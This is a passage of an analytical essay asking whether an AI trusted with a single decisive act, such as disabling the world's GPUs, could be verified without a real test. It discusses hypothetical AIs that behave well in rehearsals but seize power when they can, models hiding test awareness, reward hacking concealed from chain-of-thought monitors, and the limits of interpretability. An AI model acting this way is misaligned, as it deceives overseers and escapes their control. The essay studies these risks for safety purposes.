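Suppose the developer has used all of these methods and the results are perfect. The AI spared every hospital in the simulations, disabled only the marked machines in the exercises, and stopped whenever its operators told it to. The decisive deployment would still be unverified, because nobody has seen the AI perform the real task. The AI might still succeed. Engineers can have good reason to think a new bridge is sound before anyone drives across it. But such reasons have to come from something other than a test of the real thing, and Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how good they can be for an AI.

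### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians can put an exact value on a record with no failures. Suppose that an AI fails each trial with the same unknown probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. If a value of $p$ would make this chance less than 5 per cent, the clean record is good evidence against it. The highest value that survives is the solution of

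$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use in drug regulation, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that not observing a side effect does not prove that the treatment never causes it, and advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it.

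The rule applies only to cases like those in the trials. A study of 3,000 adults puts no upper bound on the risk to newborn babies. Similarly, 3,000 clean rehearsals put an upper bound on the failure rate in rehearsals but not in the real event, because an event in which the AI really can disable the world's chips could not have been among the 3,000.

The main difficulty is that the developer cannot run even one trial of the real event, not that it would need many. If it could run such trials, five clean ones would establish with 95 per cent confidence that the AI met Yudkowsky's standard of a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI that failed half the time would pass all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

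Tests provide more evidence about common faults than rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test, and compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. The clean record multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Kaur also requires that the tests represent real use and that the model not pass merely because it is familiar with them. A developer can pay for more prompts, but no amount of spending would make rehearsals represent the GPU task.

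### Two policies with the same record

Two imaginary policies show why more tests of the same kind would not help. Policy A spares bystanders and obeys the order to stop in every situation. Policy B does exactly the same unless it has a real opportunity to overpower its operators, and then it takes the opportunity. Let $D$ be the results of all the rehearsals. No safe rehearsal contains such an opportunity, so both policies make $D$ equally likely, and Bayes' rule gives

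$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If the developer initially thought A was ten times as likely as B, a million perfect rehearsals should not change that estimate.

Testing could reveal much more if even a few tests contained the opportunity. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses models that misbehave only when a trigger is present. Suppose the trigger is always present in real use but in only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tests, and that a model either always fails when it meets the trigger or never does. After $m$ random tests, any method of estimating the real failure rate has a worst-case average error of at least $\tfrac14(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If one test in 1,000 has the trigger, 3,000 tests reduce this minimum to about 1 percentage point. If no test has it, the minimum stays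 at 25 percentage points however many tests the developer runs.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves more generally that if two policies agree in every situation a test can reach, no analysis of the results can distinguish them. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to comply when the prompt made it obvious that this was a test, and to behave differently when the prompt only implied it. This shows that policies like B can exist, but not that ordinary training tends to produce them. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that testing is still useful because it rules out every policy that misbehaves in the tests.

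The fewer clues an AI has about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. With no clues, its behaviour could not differ at all, and the proof would not apply. But policy B responds to having real power, and no safe rehearsal can give the AI that power.

The tests don't change the starting odds between policies that pass them, so how much to worry about such a policy depends on how likely it was to begin with. A policy that behaves well until it meets somebody called Ermintrude would pass, but it is easy to dismiss because nothing in training would favour it. Policy B is harder to dismiss because power over one's operators is useful for almost any goal, so many different faults in an AI's motives could lead to the same betrayal.

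Other kinds of evidence could change the odds greatly. Suppose a method flagged policy B nine times out of ten and wrongly flagged policy A one time in ten. If it flagged nothing in a single run, the odds that the policy was A would rise ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, an ordinary benchmark for a fault with a rate of 0.1 per cent would need about 4,400 prompts to raise the odds as much. But the method would have to examine something other than behaviour in safe rehearsals, such as the network's internal activity, because A and B behave identically in those rehearsals.

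### What a guarantee would require

Machine learning has a general theory of when a rule learned in one setting will work in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then used by a new one. The filter's error for the new user is at most its error on the old email, plus a distance between the two kinds of email, plus the error of the best single filter for both. In symbols, leaving out a correction for the size of the samples, this is

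$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\epsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(\mathcal D_S,\mathcal D_T)+\lambda$$

Here $h$ is the learned rule, and $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are its error rates in training and in use. $\mathcal D_S$ and $\mathcal D_T$ are the distributions of situations in those two settings. The middle term is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules the AI could have learned, between how often the two rules disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. It lies between 0 and 1. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule could achieve.

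For the GPU task, $h$ might be the AI's rule for deciding whether an action is allowed. Rehearsals measure its training error, and enough training might bring that close to zero, but the distance is harder to measure. With the spam filter, the developer can estimate the distance by collecting some of the new user's messages and training a program to tell them from the old ones, without knowing which are spam. For the GPU task, the developer has no situations from the real event to collect, and situations from a simulator would only give the distance to the simulator.

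Policies A and B never disagree in rehearsals. If they disagreed in every situation during the real event, the distance would be 1, and the formula would allow any error rate.

Calculating $\lambda$ would require the correct verdicts for the real event, which nobody has. It is reasonable to assume that $\lambda$ is small for spam, because people mostly agree on what counts as spam. But they have no settled view on whether an AI may shut down a data centre that trains AI on one floor and stores medical records on the next. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives a simpler example, in which a robot learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop. If the robot later finds a vase there, its training is equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

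The developer cannot solve both problems by choosing a more flexible network. Such a network could learn more rules, and the best of them might fit both settings better, which would lower $\lambda$. But more rules also make more pairs of rules that might disagree in the real event, so the distance may grow and cannot shrink.

The formula gives an upper limit, so large terms do not mean that the AI will fail. Policies trained in simulation often work on real robots even when no useful guarantee applies. The formula also assumes that the AI's actions do not affect which situations it meets, but in the GPU task each action would change what the AI met next.

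### What might appear only with real power

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect trouble when an AI moves from rehearsal to real deployment. He argues that an AI that is not yet aligned can be trained only where it cannot do serious harm, so its alignment has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. He adds that an AI much smarter than people could be dangerous even if they only read what it wrote. In that case, asking the finished AI for a practice plan would already be a risk, and the developer would have to rehearse with a weaker one.

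But he regards greater intelligence as a drastic change in its own right, because it gives an AI new options and probably new ways of thinking. A fault that the developer suppressed earlier may then return. For example, a weak version of the AI might obey the order to stop because it cannot think of an alternative, but a stronger version might realize that it could prevent anyone from sending the order.

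Yudkowsky also expects many faults to be absent from weaker systems. His example is an AI that makes its behaviour look better to deceive its developers. With nothing else to go on, he guesses that this fault would appear about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, with roughly half appearing later. A developer could try to provoke the later ones early, but to succeed it would have to predict them all, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still worked on the real problems.

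Yudkowsky's figure of a half is, as he says, a guess from one example. Models too weak to cause a catastrophe have already shown behaviour that looks like deception, including falsifying data in Apollo's tests. Researchers can therefore study this behaviour safely, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning many other faults have yet to appear.

For the GPU task, the most important fault may be impossible to provoke safely. An AI biding its time must judge whether it can already defeat its operators and whether waiting another month would help. It really faces that choice only when it has a good chance of winning. Yudkowsky points out that the operators would be in an unfamiliar situation too. They would have practised giving the stop order to an AI that could not harm them, and their methods might fail with one that could.

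*A Closer Look at Before and After*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares judging an AI by its behaviour in training to choosing a dictator. To decide whether to put a co-worker called Bob in charge of the country, someone might first make him the mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople are watching Bob, and they can beat him up or deny him the real job. His good behaviour in the town is therefore weak evidence of whether he would later order the army to intimidate parliament. The trial is still somewhat useful, because it would expose Bob if he could not resist even small abuses.

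Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a good enough theory of how minds work could predict an AI's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in training. But the theory would be untested in the case that mattered. They give the example of Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions in a thousand areas and would still fail for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Before physicists understood why, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

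Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sees the same gap but is less sure that it can't be closed. His 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* defines a *safe input* as a situation in which the AI has no option to cause a catastrophe, and a *dangerous input* as one in which it does. The developer has to produce good behaviour on dangerous inputs by training and testing on safe ones, and cannot try again after a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks it might not be so difficult on its own, but he describes five problems that make it harder, all of which would affect the GPU task.

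Even on safe inputs, the developer may not be able to tell whether the AI behaved well, for example because a rehearsal involves millions of actions. Developers who do recognize bad behaviour may still be unable to correct it. They can see when a user has tricked a chatbot into breaking its rules, but they have not managed to make their models immune to such tricks. In the GPU task, teaching the AI to spare hospitals in one kind of network might introduce new mistakes in another.

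Some other inputs would be safe to test, but the developer has no way to produce them. Nobody can observe how the AI would behave if it were much more intelligent, and the developer could not run thousands of episodes of a job that lasts for years, such as preventing new GPU clusters. The AI might also be working against its developer and behaving well to get the real opportunity. Nobody understands a network's internal workings well enough to read its motives from them, so the developer could not tell by inspecting the network whether it had trained policy A or policy B.

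Carlsmith considers deliberate deception the hardest of these problems. He thinks experiments on safe inputs would be much more informative if the developer could rule it out. Suppose, for example, that an AI must not press a button that gives it more computing power, and that it has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developer could train it to leave the button alone around other people, but exclude fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills from the training. If the AI also left the button alone when it met those fans, that would be strong evidence that it would do the same around Dolphins fans.

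For the GPU task, the developer could keep certain types of building or network out of training in the same way. But one building differs from another roughly as Jets fans differ from Patriots fans, while the real event differs from every rehearsal because it gives the AI real power. Carlsmith acknowledges this limit and says that some "stepping into the unknown" may be unavoidable. He recommends increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then testing the finished version thoroughly. The AI would at least not become smarter and more powerful at the same time. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about intelligence, provided the finished AI is not already too dangerous to test.

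### How far trust can go without a test

People often trust each other, reasonably, without a test of the exact situation. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend may never have had the chance. But much of that confidence comes from experience with other people. Friends have had countless opportunities to kill each other and have almost never taken them, so we know that kindness in small matters is a good guide to how a friend would act. No AI has ever had the power to disable the world's chips, and nobody knows how well an AI's conduct in small matters predicts what it would do with that power.

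Carlsmith expects developers to test AIs far more thoroughly than anyone tests a person. He thinks people could come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to refuse an option to take over the world. That is plausible, but few people would give even a friend that option. As Carlsmith says, the AI ultimately has to be safe, not just safer than a human.

He also replies that an AI needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it meets, which is especially relevant to a single deployment. If policy B would make the AI betray its operators only during a war, and the AI did the task in peacetime, policy B would be as safe as policy A. The developer could also choose the timing and withhold any tools the AI did not need. But the developer could not avoid the most important situation, in which the AI has the power to cause a catastrophe, because any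 AI able to disable every GPU on Earth has that power.

In a later essay in the same series, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith compares judging actions to classifying images. Image classifiers make odd mistakes, and people can construct pictures that fool a classifier but not a person. Yet classifiers can recognize cats in photographs unlike those they were trained on. An AI might likewise reliably tell which actions follow its instructions, even if it does so in a strange way. Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares mostly show that an AI's motives will not carry over perfectly to new situations, without showing that the result will be catastrophic.

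Good behaviour can carry over imperfectly from training to deployment and still be good enough. Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from others. Such programs can still be worth using, because people can check them and correct them after a mistake. Carlsmith likewise expects that if a few copies of an AI occasionally misbehave, most of the others will help deal with them. A decisive deployment may allow no such recovery, since a single wrong decision among thousands could be impossible to undo. Carlsmith agrees that the standards for an AI that might destroy the world should be "radically higher" than for an image classifier.

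His most important reply is that an AI's motives may not need to be perfectly accurate. Suppose training produces an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. If the AI tried to maximise schmonesty, it would seek out extreme cases, where the two concepts might differ enormously. But if it used schmonesty only to rule out actions, and chose among the rest on other grounds, the concept would only have to give the right answer about the actions the AI actually considers. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases without either being likely to lie in an ordinary one.

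Carlsmith grants that a slightly wrong long-term goal could be disastrous if an AI pursued it hard enough, but he says he has seen no similar argument that a slightly wrong filter would lead an AI to seize power. The lack of such an argument is a strong reason not to assume that imperfect training would produce policy B.

The reply is less reassuring for the GPU task than for most jobs. Carlsmith himself describes the problem of the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, in which an AI pursuing a demanding goal finds a harmful action that its filter fails to block. A task covering the whole world would offer many such actions to try. The filter would also need an exception for the job itself. Carlsmith is optimistic about writing good instructions partly because the worst kinds of behaviour are easy to name, and his examples in the earlier essay include hacking into data centres and evading human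 monitoring. An AI sent to disable other people's GPUs might have to do some of those things, so its instructions could not simply forbid them all.

Despite these replies, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to trust that AIs will turn down power if they are smarter than people and have strange motives. He would prefer to use less capable AIs, with fewer dangerous options, to work out how to make the next generation safe. That would postpone the leap to dangerous inputs and make each leap smaller, but it would not verify an AI for the GPU task.

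A developer that cannot verify an AI in advance could at least train it to notice unfamiliar situations and ask for help. Plaut and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin. At any point, the agent could hand over the rest of the level to an expert. Two methods worked best. In one, the agent asked for help when it rated no action clearly above the others. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, which worked because an agent that has been playing for a long time has probably missed the coin. Some of the more sophisticated ways of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.

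Asking for help late matters little in CoinRun, because running past the coin does no harm. In the GPU task, the AI might already have shut down a hospital by the time it asked. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned AI would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Policy B might ask for help in every rehearsal but not in the real event.

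## What has stood in for a full test when people attempted something once?

People have sometimes gone ahead with a large undertaking that they could not test in full, relying on other evidence that it would work.

| Attempt | Tested beforehand | Inferred | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium bomb, Hiroshima, 1945 | Parts of the bomb, and samples of the uranium | The whole bomb would explode | It did |
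| Castle Bravo, a US hydrogen bomb test, 1954 | Earlier bombs of other designs | An explosion of about 6 megatons | 15 megatons |
| Apollo 11, 1969 | Every part of the trip except the last descent, the landing and take-off from the Moon | Those parts would work too | The crew landed and came home |
| First Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | Its guidance software, on an older rocket | The software would suit the new rocket | The rocket blew up within a minute |
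| US nuclear warheads since 1992 | More than 1,000 earlier nuclear explosions | Ageing warheads would still work | Nobody has set one off to find out |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm found in 2010 | Reportedly, its effect on copies of the target's equipment | It would damage one Iranian plant | It did, and also spread around the world |

### Trusting a theory

The designers of the Hiroshima bomb skipped a full test partly because it would have used up nearly all their enriched uranium. They were also confident the bomb would work, because the design was simple, they had tested its parts separately, and they had measured the uranium's behavior in the laboratory. They needed the theory to hold only in conditions fairly close to those in which they had checked it. The bomb worked, and by the end of 1945 it had killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people.

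The same laboratory did not trust its physics enough to skip a test of the plutonium bomb. It had planned to use the simple design for plutonium as well, based on measurements of tiny samples. But in 1944 the first plutonium from a reactor behaved differently, and the laboratory had to switch to a much more intricate design. It tested that design in New Mexico in July 1945, and the explosion was equivalent to between 20,000 and 25,000 tons of TNT. The physicists' guesses in a betting pool beforehand had ranged from zero to 45,000 tons, and theory can't stand in for a test when experts disagree that much.

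Castle Bravo went wrong even though its designers had much more experience. By 1954 the United States had set off dozens of nuclear explosions, including a thermonuclear one in 1952. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers believed one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would be inert. It reacted, and the explosion was two and a half times as large as expected. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths. The designers had included lithium in their calculations, but nothing in those calculations would have shown that their assumption about it was wrong.

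Nielsen contrasts this with a calculation that proved correct. In 1946 physicists studied whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and they concluded that it could not. He is glad that the physicists' mistake was about lithium rather than nitrogen.

The difference was not only luck. The Bravo designers were making a best estimate, which one wrong assumption could ruin. The 1946 physicists needed only to show that a fire in the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, so they could deliberately assume that nitrogen was far more reactive than they believed. Even with that assumption, they found that the fire would die out. Such an argument can survive a mistake about the details, although the physicists still wanted more work on the question because they had so little experimental data.

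AI developers can sometimes argue in the same way, by assuming that an AI has the worst possible motives and showing that it still lacks the means to do much harm. This works for an AI that can only sort invoices, but not for one that can disable every GPU on Earth, because the developer deliberately gave it the means. Its safety depends on its motives, and nobody knows how to set a conservative limit on how bad those could be.

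Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Newton's mechanics shows how far a theory can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. The energy needed to bring a spacecraft up to a given speed provides a measure of the error. If $\beta$ is the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the ratio of the true energy, from Einstein's theory, to Newton's figure is

$$\frac{E_{\text{Einstein}}}{E_{\text{Newton}}}=\frac{2}{\beta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}}-1\right)$$

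Apollo 11 left for the Moon at about 11 kilometres a second. At that speed, Newton's formula for kinetic energy gives a figure about one part in a billion too low, an error no engineer would have noticed. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the true kinetic energy is 3.2 times Newton's figure, so a spacecraft carrying only enough fuel to supply Newton's figure would never reach that speed.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who offer the Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have an enormous record of correct predictions. A regulator would still have to refuse permission because the theory did not quite explain the orbit of Mercury. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any real regulator would refuse on those grounds.

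The history of astronomy suggests that the regulator's job would be even harder. In the 1840s Uranus was also straying from its predicted path, but Newton's theory was not at fault. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet must be pulling on Uranus, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he said. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet does not exist. Nobody at the time could have known which anomaly was a missing planet and which was a flaw in the theory. A rule against acting on any theory with unexplained anomalies would forbid nearly everything, so it makes sense only where a failure would be beyond repair, as it would be in the GPU task.

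### Rehearsing in stages

NASA tested most of the Moon landing mission in stages before attempting the whole. Robot probes landed on the Moon from 1966 and showed that the surface would bear a spacecraft's weight. Apollo 8 carried people around the Moon without a lander, Apollo 9 tried out the lander in orbit around the Earth, and in May 1969 Apollo 10 took one to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and back. Only the last part of the descent, the landing and the take-off were new on Apollo 11. The take-off engine had already fired in space on earlier flights, but never from the Moon's surface.

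The rehearsals were useful largely because things went wrong in them. In January 1967 a fire during a practice countdown killed three astronauts, and NASA redesigned the spacecraft. On Apollo 10 a wrongly set switch sent the lander into a spin for several seconds. Shortly before Apollo 11 flew, controllers called off a simulated landing because of a computer alarm they should have ignored, so they drew up a list of which alarms mattered. When alarms of the same kind sounded during the real descent, the controllers told the crew to carry on.

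Something similar happens in AI when a developer releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and gives them more freedom as they prove reliable. This is probably the most useful of the substitutes for ordinary work. But Apollo's stages had two advantages that the GPU task lacks. Rehearsing a landing did not change the Moon, but the owners of the world's chips would respond to rehearsals of the GPU task. A lunar lander also can't behave well in a rehearsal in order to be allowed to fly. Castle Bravo's lithium surprised people without any deception, but a misaligned AI might be hiding something. Its last stage would also differ from the earlier ones, because only then would it have what Carlsmith calls dangerous inputs.

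Ariane 5 shows that a good record can mislead even without deception. The European rocket's guidance software had worked on its predecessor, Ariane 4, so engineers reused it. The new rocket built up sideways speed faster, and a number in the software became too large for the space set aside for it. The guidance system shut down, and the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The code that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The official inquiry concluded that a ground test using the new rocket's flight path would have exposed the fault, but nobody had run one.

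Stuxnet is the closest of these cases to the GPU task, because it was meant to disable particular machines that belonged to somebody else. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to it. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested the worm on centrifuges like those at Natanz, the Iranian plant it damaged, and its reporter David Sanger reported a year later that the United States had also built replicas. The plant apparently lost around a thousand centrifuges. But the worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, which is how security researchers found it.

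How the worm got out is disputed. Officials told Sanger that a faulty version had left the plant on an engineer's computer, while security companies later traced the earliest known infections to Iranian contractors. Either way, the replicas reproduced the machines at Natanz but not the people who carried computers in and out. The rehearsal was therefore a good test of whether the worm could do its job but a poor test of whether it would stay within its limits. The spread did little physical damage because few other places had the equipment the worm targeted. GPUs are widespread, so an AI sent to attack them could do much more damage if it spread.

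### Old data and ways to abort

In 1992 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them. Its weapons laboratories have since maintained the warheads by taking samples apart, running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and simulating the rest on some of the world's largest computers. They check the simulations against records of more than 1,000 real tests. Each year the laboratory directors report whether they need another nuclear test.

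Nuclear weapons simulation is the best example of a simulation replacing a test, and it depends on staying close to designs that people have already tested. In the 2000s the US government proposed a new warhead that it planned to certify without a nuclear explosion. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reported in 2007 that certification was not yet assured, and Congress cut off the funding. If simulations of a somewhat new bomb were in doubt after 1,000 test explosions, a simulation of the GPU task would be in far more doubt, because there are no earlier examples. Small errors would also add up over the task's many steps. The laboratories could return to testing if they lost confidence in their simulations, which nobody could do with a GPU task.

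Another substitute is a way out if things go wrong. Until the moment of landing, the Apollo 11 crew could have abandoned the descent, dropped the lower half of the lander and flown back up on a separate engine. The lander also had a backup guidance computer from a different manufacturer, with its own software. A way out is useful only if it doesn't share the fault that made it necessary. Ariane 5's backup ran the same program as the main system and failed in the same way, a fraction of a second before the main system did.

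By that standard an order to stop is a weak safeguard, because it works only if the AI obeys, and the fault may be that it doesn't. A switch that cuts the AI's power without its cooperation would be closer to Apollo's separate engine. But an AI able to reach chips across the world could probably also run on machines that its operators don't control. Stopping the GPU task halfway would also leave a large part of the world's computers broken, whereas the Apollo crew would have come home safely after an abort.

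### Could reading an AI's internal workings replace a test?

A theory is the substitute for a full test that AI most obviously lacks. The main candidate to supply one is *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. If researchers could read a network's motives from its internal activity, they might be able to distinguish an AI that accepts human control from one that is waiting for a chance to resist it, which no safe rehearsal can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on interpretability that recent breakthroughs had convinced him it had a real chance of success, but he warned that AI itself was further ahead and advancing very fast.

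The most ambitious version of the idea has since lost support. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from taking networks apart completely to solving practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. That team had long tried to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

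Part of the difficulty is that the GPU task requires proof that something is absent. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* asks how researchers who found no sign of deception could know that they had not missed it. A commenter on the essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a network, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where deception might remain. That would be an excellent safeguard, but nobody is close to understanding so much of a large model.

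Partial methods have made more progress. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model. One receives a list of numbers, $h$, which records the activity at a given moment, and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

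$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat h$$

Training rewards the pair when $\hat h$ is close to $h$. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative during training.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed times when the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In another trial, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave.

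For the GPU task, the weak point is again the training signal. The reward depends on the reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, so a description could mislead a person and still help the second copy recover the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, which they could do because the models and situations were available to examine. Their trial with the misaligned model also had a known answer. Nobody knows what the activity of an AI with real power over the world's computers would look like, or whether a tool tuned on weaker models would describe it correctly.

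Better tools would not remove Yudkowsky and Soares's objection that any theory of an AI's mind would be untested in the case that mattered. Researchers might use such a theory to design a simulation that put the AI in almost the same internal state as a real chance to take over, but they would have only the theory as grounds for thinking the two states were alike. If the AI had changed greatly since they studied it, or had built a successor, they would need another untested theory of how such minds change. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that researchers could not be certain, but an imperfect reading of the AI's internal state can still be strong evidence if it stays accurate in the new conditions.

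Anthropic's assessment falls between those positions. Lindsey reports that it has been difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but that translating internal activity into text works well enough to be the basis of monitors the company already uses. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. In ordinary use, they can be one defence among several, and it may be possible to recover from a missed warning. In a decisive deployment, they would have to substitute for much of the missing test.

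An easier way to look inside an AI is to read its chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend watching this text for signs of an intent to misbehave. They add that the method misses some misbehaviour and that developers could easily spoil it through how they train their models.

Google has since measured one way that training can make a model's written reasoning less useful for catching reward hacking. A penalty for reward hacking was accidentally acting on a model's reasoning as well as on its answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, while features of the answers that suggest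 hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention, and that somebody relying on it would therefore have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

In a comparison run, the reasoning was hidden from the process that gave out penalties, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which makes the cause fairly clear. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer preparing an AI for the GPU task would be under strong pressure to penalize it. If the AI wrote in a rehearsal that it might keep its access to other people's machines, the obvious response would be to penalize the remark, but the AI might then stop writing about the plan without giving it up.

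Leaving a model's written reasoning alone may not keep it informative either. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not exist yet. Models are also becoming less dependent on written reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

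## Does reducing AI risk require a single decisive act at all?

If many smaller jobs could make the world safe without a single decisive act, developers could practise most of those jobs, score the results and correct their mistakes. Early in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that smaller jobs would not be enough.

He argues that restraint by the leading developers would only delay the spread of dangerous AI unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Building only weak, harmless AI doesn't help either. A sponge is very safe, he says, but building one does not stop a careless rival (his usual example is Facebook's AI laboratory) from destroying the world six months later.

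Yudkowsky also rules out an AI that is too weak to be dangerous but can still stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He thinks having GPT-4 post scientific arguments on Twitter to improve public debate would be "cool" but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory, or an open-source group a year later. An AI that could stop them would need abilities beyond its developers' own, and he compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

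This is a good argument against relying on a weak AI to stop every rival by itself, but it is less convincing as an argument for a pivotal act because it assumes that an AI has to stop the rivals.

### Many smaller jobs

Christiano calls the notion of a pivotal act "misguided" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that AI could permanently overpower humanity, perhaps abruptly, and that persuading everyone not to build it is a difficult policy problem. But he thinks well-behaved AIs could reduce the danger a little at a time, without any one contribution having to be decisive. They could speed up alignment research and demonstrate the risks convincingly. They could also use up "free energy", by which he means opportunities that a misaligned AI might exploit to grow explosively. For example, if AIs had already fixed most of the world's insecure computers, a hostile AI would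 have fewer to take over.

Christiano expects training to work in a similar way. The first AIs to transform technology will probably learn smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects alongside many people. He says Yudkowsky's argument about a million failed attempts at building microscopic machines ignores this kind of system. In an ordinary engineering project, people test the parts and then the prototypes, so almost every stage provides a training signal.

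The reviewer who revisited Yudkowsky's list in 2026 thought Christiano had predicted current training very well. AI companies spend billions of dollars on practice environments for particular kinds of work, such as software development, and people then use the models as collaborators. The models have since become more independent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Chen and colleagues showed that AI agents have also devised training that corrects known faults in other models. AIs are therefore helping with alignment before any of them could carry out the GPU task. This supports Christiano, although Yudkowsky claimed only that no weak AI could stop every rival, which leaves room for weak AIs to be useful in other ways.

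Commenters on the 2026 review disagreed about whether this help will arrive fast enough. One argued that companies can most easily train AIs on work that a program can check, which includes much of the work of making AI more powerful but not the conceptual side of alignment. Others replied that developers can score many useful safety tasks, such as spotting when a model has cheated. One added that AI had produced stronger published results in safety research than in capabilities research, partly because the safety experiments need less computing power. Dividing the work into small tasks supplies a training signal for most of it, but not for judging whether an alignment method would work on a superintelligence, which nobody can yet score.

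### Who should do the stopping

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to AI developers even planning a pivotal act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets every project continue, one of them probably will. But Critch doesn't think this means the first careful developer should shut down the others by force. The developer would probably have other surprising technology before it had an AI capable of that, and could show it to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help to regulate AI.

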